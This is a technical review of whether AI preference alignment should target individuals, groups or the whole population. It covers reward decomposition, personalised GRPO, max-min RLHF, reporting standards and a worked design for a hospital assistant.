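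1. Every way of combining people's preferences involves a value judgement.
2. A combined target fails people who differ from the majority.
3. Disagreement carries information about people's tasks, expertise, values and culture.
4. Personalisation helps the people whom pooling fails without making anyone else worse off.
5. Developers can afford the computing and data that personalisation requires.
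6. Limits on what a model may personalise can keep the risks manageable.

The claim about value judgements draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea uses the theorem only as motivation, because reward models work with scores and probabilities, not rankings. The claim holds without the theorem, because pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, a rule that few developers choose deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors. But personalisation involves a value judgement too, since it gives full weight to the person asking and none to anyone else the answer affects.

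Pooling has its best theoretical support where one decision binds everyone. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that individuals and society all choose consistently between uncertain prospects, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. This supports a pooled target when everyone has to receive the same response. When responses can differ, the same sum favours personalisation:

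$$\sum_u \max_y r_u(y) \;\ge\; \max_y \sum_u r_u(y)$$

Giving each user their own best response produces at least as much total utility as giving everyone the best single response, but in practice a developer may not be able to find each user's best response.

The potential gain is large if people differ in several ways at once. Suppose 60% of users hold the majority preference on each of formality, detail and style, and the three preferences are independent. A model that follows the majority on each satisfies only 22% of users on all three.

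### How much data a personal target needs

A personal model has to learn from one person's feedback, while a pooled model learns from everyone's. The trade-off is the same as for estimates about small groups. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single vote and $\tau^2$ the variance of true preferences between users, a user's own $n$ votes predict that user's preference better than the population average does once

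$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

If preferences average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this takes more than 24 votes from each user. If the standard deviation is 30 points, two votes are enough.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, provide some of the strongest evidence for pooling. They split each user's reward into a shared part and a personal part:

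$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the vector that an existing reward model computes for a prompt and response, and $V$ is a set of reward directions shared by all users. The weights $\bar w$ apply to everyone, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a pooled model, so the change in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

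On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personal terms gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For new users with only five comparisons, adding a personal term lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even with 50 comparisons the personalised model was no better than the pooled one. The method can find strong individual preferences. After the researchers planted an artificial preference signal in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But it could still have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the existing reward model does not represent in a suitable form.

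*DesignPref* (2025) found the opposite for visual design. Models fitted to one designer's judgements predicted that designer's choices better than pooled models did, even when the pooled model was trained on about twenty times as many labels. Both results are consistent with the inequality above, because personal data help more when tastes differ more.

The new users with five comparisons were worse off with personalisation, so the claim that nobody loses from it is too strong. Gârbacea cites average gains of 15–30% on LaMP, but some users could still have lost. Gârbacea also argues that people who are satisfied with pooled models have never had a personalised one to compare. PRISM-X let people compare the two, and they only slightly preferred the personalised one.

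### Cost, privacy and bounds

Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle than computing to giving each user a personalised model. Even preferences about style can reveal someone's politics or health, and a pooled model needs no profile of its users once training is over. Computing is less of a problem because, as Gârbacea points out, one system can use a single graphics processor to serve thousands of users, each with their own small set of extra parameters.

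Federated learning is a partial remedy, because each device trains on its owner's data and sends back changes to the model instead of the data. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) compared several starting points for personal reward models trained this way. A single shared model was the best starting point, even compared with separate models for groups whose preferences the researchers knew. But the resulting personal model still contains information about its user, so a developer has to protect it.

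Gârbacea's bounded personalisation divides model behaviour into three categories. A model may freely adapt its style, tone, length and format. It needs safeguards such as transparency and user control on value-laden or emotionally charged topics. Facts, safety-critical information and protection from harm must be the same for everyone. The dividing line is again whether behaviour mainly affects the user or affects others, although a wrong drug dose may harm only the person who asked. Gârbacea proposes setting the bounds through transparent deliberation whose results people can contest, so bounded personalisation still depends on a collective decision.

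Much of the dispute is easier to resolve if a developer separates the choice of target from the choice of data. Judged by total utility, individual targets are better wherever responses can differ between users, but the evidence on data favours learning from many people. *One Adapts to Any* combines the two by learning shared reward functions and a common set of starting weights, then adjusting those weights with a few judgements from each new user. *PerSPL* (2026) adds responses from a shared pool to each user's labelled data. It labels them by predicting that user's preferences and discards the uncertain cases.

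### Normalising rewards within the right group

A developer who has chosen a level can still lose it during reinforcement learning. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* describes what can go wrong when users with different reward levels share one average. Suppose a batch contains six responses for a majority cluster of users, with an average reward of 0.8, and two for a minority cluster that is harder to please, with an average of 0.3. The batch average is 0.675. Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO) instead uses the running mean $\mu_p$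 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of each cluster's past rewards. The last column below assumes past means of 0.8 and 0.3, and standard deviations of 0.1.

| Response | Reward | Advantage within the batch | Advantage within the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, worst two | 0.7 | +0.1 | −1 |
| Majority, middle two | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Majority, best two | 0.9 | +1.0 | +1 |
| Minority, worse one | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1 |
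| Minority, better one | 0.4 | −1.2 | +1 |

With the batch average, training discourages the minority's better response and encourages the majority's worst ones. If the model is told which cluster it is writing for, over many samples this mostly adds noise, because training discourages the minority's worse response even more. The noise affects clusters with few samples most.

The problem disappears if GRPO compares only responses to one prompt for one kind of user, which is how the paper's own training procedure samples them. Ordinary GRPO would then give the minority's two responses −1 and +1, just as P-GRPO does. The remaining difference is

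$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,\hat A_i + \frac{\mu_G - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ describe the responses to the current prompt. If the minority's responses to an easy prompt score 0.4 and 0.6, GRPO gives −1 and +1, and P-GRPO gives +1 and +3.

The paper also argues that GRPO learns less from clusters whose responses nearly always pass or nearly always fail. In its example, the average size of the advantages is 0.6 for clusters with pass rates of 90% and 10% each, and 1.0 for a cluster with a pass rate of 50%. But if all of a cluster's prompts are equally hard, P-GRPO's formula produces the same figures, so this example does not show that P-GRPO improves on GRPO.

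The experiments are better evidence. In one, users were grouped by age, gender and occupation, and an 8-billion-parameter model predicted which of several films a user watched next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| GRPO, normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 |
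| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 |

Only P-GRPO achieved a statistically significant gain over GRPO, and that gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random. P-GRPO raised accuracy but narrowed the accuracy gap between clusters by only about one point.

### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

When several groups have to share one policy, a developer also needs a rule for trading off their interests. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximising the reward of the group that does worst:

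$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Like EM-DPO, the method first alternates between sorting annotators into groups and retraining each group's reward model. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on pairs of groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the users. When the groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model was 70% accurate for one of them. Its accuracy for that group fell to 42% when the other group was ten times as large. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the untuned one, with the group that becomes the majority listed first.

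| Pair of groups | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The majority appears to lose nothing under max-min, but the evidence is weak. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The max-min model also seems to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison.

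In theory, max-min can never have a higher average reward than the policy that maximises the average, if both face the same penalty for leaving the starting model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) works out a case in which a share $\varepsilon$ of preferences is hard to serve. The average-maximising policy gives the easy cases $\Delta$ more reward and the hard cases $\Delta$ less than max-min does, so max-min lowers the average reward by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$. If one user in ten is a hard case and $\Delta$ is one point, nine users lose a point each so that the tenth can gain one, and the average falls by 0.8. The exchange can be far more uneven. Max-min would lower the reward of nine users by three points each to raise the tenth user's by 0.1, provided the tenth remained the worst off.

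Max-min also requires rewards to be comparable between groups. This needs a common zero, which Shirali and colleagues showed that preference comparisons do not provide. The developer can set one by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, but must still assume that a one-point gain means the same to every group. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the extreme case in a family of aggregation rules, so a developer who finds its drawbacks too great can consider a less extreme rule.

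Pooling data across groups can help a developer protect a small minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF* in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. Max-min approached parity between the groups only when the minority made up about 20% of the population. Each group's reward model had learned from that group's data alone, so the minority's was inaccurate. Its method instead learns shared features from everyone's data and uses each group's data only to weight them, which improved win rates by up to 20%.

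*One Adapts to Any* applies a related idea to individuals by giving more weight in training to users whose preferences are hard to learn. This disadvantages other users less than max-min does, because each user keeps their own weights. But a user's preferences may be hard to learn just because their choices are inconsistent, in which case the extra weight would add noise.

### What each claim has to report

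Wu and Bodhwani propose that researchers report, at minimum, the objective, whose judgements they used and how they sampled those people, how they collected the judgements and candidate responses, how they obtained the model's answers, and which metric tests the claim. The remaining requirements depend on the level of preference targeted.

| Claim | Results to report |
|---|---|
| Users prefer their personalised model | Distribution of per-user scores, from the users' own blind judgements |
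| The model serves every group | Each group's error, size and confidence interval, including the worst group's |
| The model matches the population | Population error and the average of the groups' errors |
| The model meets a shared standard | Failure rate against independently verified answers, overall and by group |

The choice of average can change the conclusion. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for a group of 700 people, 12% for a group of 250 and 40% for a group of 50. The average over people is 12%, the average over groups is 21% and the worst group's error is 40%. The average over people suits a claim about a typical person, while the worst group's error suits a claim that every group is well served.

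For predicted distributions of answers, the gap between disaggregated and aggregate error is

$$\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{TVD}_g - \mathrm{TVD}_{\text{population}}$$

The gap is zero when the groups' errors do not cancel, and 0.6 in Wu and Bodhwani's example of the model that swaps two groups' answers. Errors cannot cancel in this way when the measure is accuracy, so the spread between groups is more useful there. In the film experiment, variational preference learning had almost the same average accuracy as P-GRPO but twice the spread between clusters.

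Worst-group error needs a confidence interval because taking the maximum tends to pick groups with unlucky samples. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 20% and researchers test 25 people from each, the worst group's measured error will typically be a little over 30%. Testing the apparent worst group again on fresh data removes this bias.

### A design for 1,000 users

A hospital group might have an assistant for its 1,000 staff (700 nurses, 250 doctors and 50 pharmacists). The assistant answers individual questions and also produces one handover template that everyone must use.

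| Level | Claim | Data | Objective | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Users on average prefer their personal version to the pooled one | 40 comparisons from each user, linked to an identifier, including 10 repeats | Maximise personal reward, within the shared standard | Each user's blind win rate on 20 new prompts |
| Group | Explanations suit every role | Common prompts and responses that all staff judge, with their roles recorded | Fit a reward for each role, starting from the shared one | Error for each role, with intervals |
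| Population | The template is the best single choice that leaves no role worse off | Ratings of the current template and the candidates, from all staff | Maximise average gain, with no role below zero | Average gain, and gain for each role |
| Shared standard | Drug doses are correct | Questions with answers that pharmacists have verified | Require a minimum score, whatever users prefer | Failure rate, tested on the personal versions |

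Adding a term for the user's role to the formula from Eldagla and colleagues gives one reward model for the first two levels:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_{\text{role}(u)} + \delta_u)$$

Training penalises large values of both $\delta$ terms, so a user with little feedback gets nearly the same reward model as others in their role. The developer can remove each term and measure the loss of accuracy on comparisons held back from training. If the personal terms don't improve accuracy, the developer has no reason to keep personal profiles, and dropping them also resolves the privacy concern.

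Suppose the personal terms do help, and the personal version wins 56% of the final comparisons on average. Per-user win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, but chance alone would produce about 11. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 10 points for the true win rates. If these follow a normal curve, roughly 28% of users, or 280 people, would be better off with the pooled version. Twenty comparisons per person are too few to identify them reliably, so the developer should let every user switch between the two versions.

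With 1,000 comparisons, the pharmacists' average win rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with 0.7 points for all staff. A 52% win rate among pharmacists would therefore not show that they benefit as a group.

For the template, suppose staff rate two candidates against the current one:

| | Nurses | Doctors | Pharmacists | Average over staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.60 |
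| Template B | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.33 |

Averaging alone selects A, while the design selects B, which is about 0.27 points worse for the average member of staff but keeps pharmacists from losing out. The hospital's managers have to decide whether that loss is acceptable, because they cannot determine this from the ratings.

To test the doses, the developer could put three questions to each of the 1,000 personal versions. If all 3,000 answers are correct, the developer can be 95% confident that the average failure rate across versions on such questions is below 0.1%. Three correct answers are very little evidence about any single user's version, so the check on doses should also run while the assistant is in use.

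The design deliberately mixes levels in two places. It uses everyone's data for the individual target, which is justified because each user then judges the result on new prompts. It also holds the personal versions to a standard that no user's preferences can change, because a wrong dose can harm a patient who never used the assistant.
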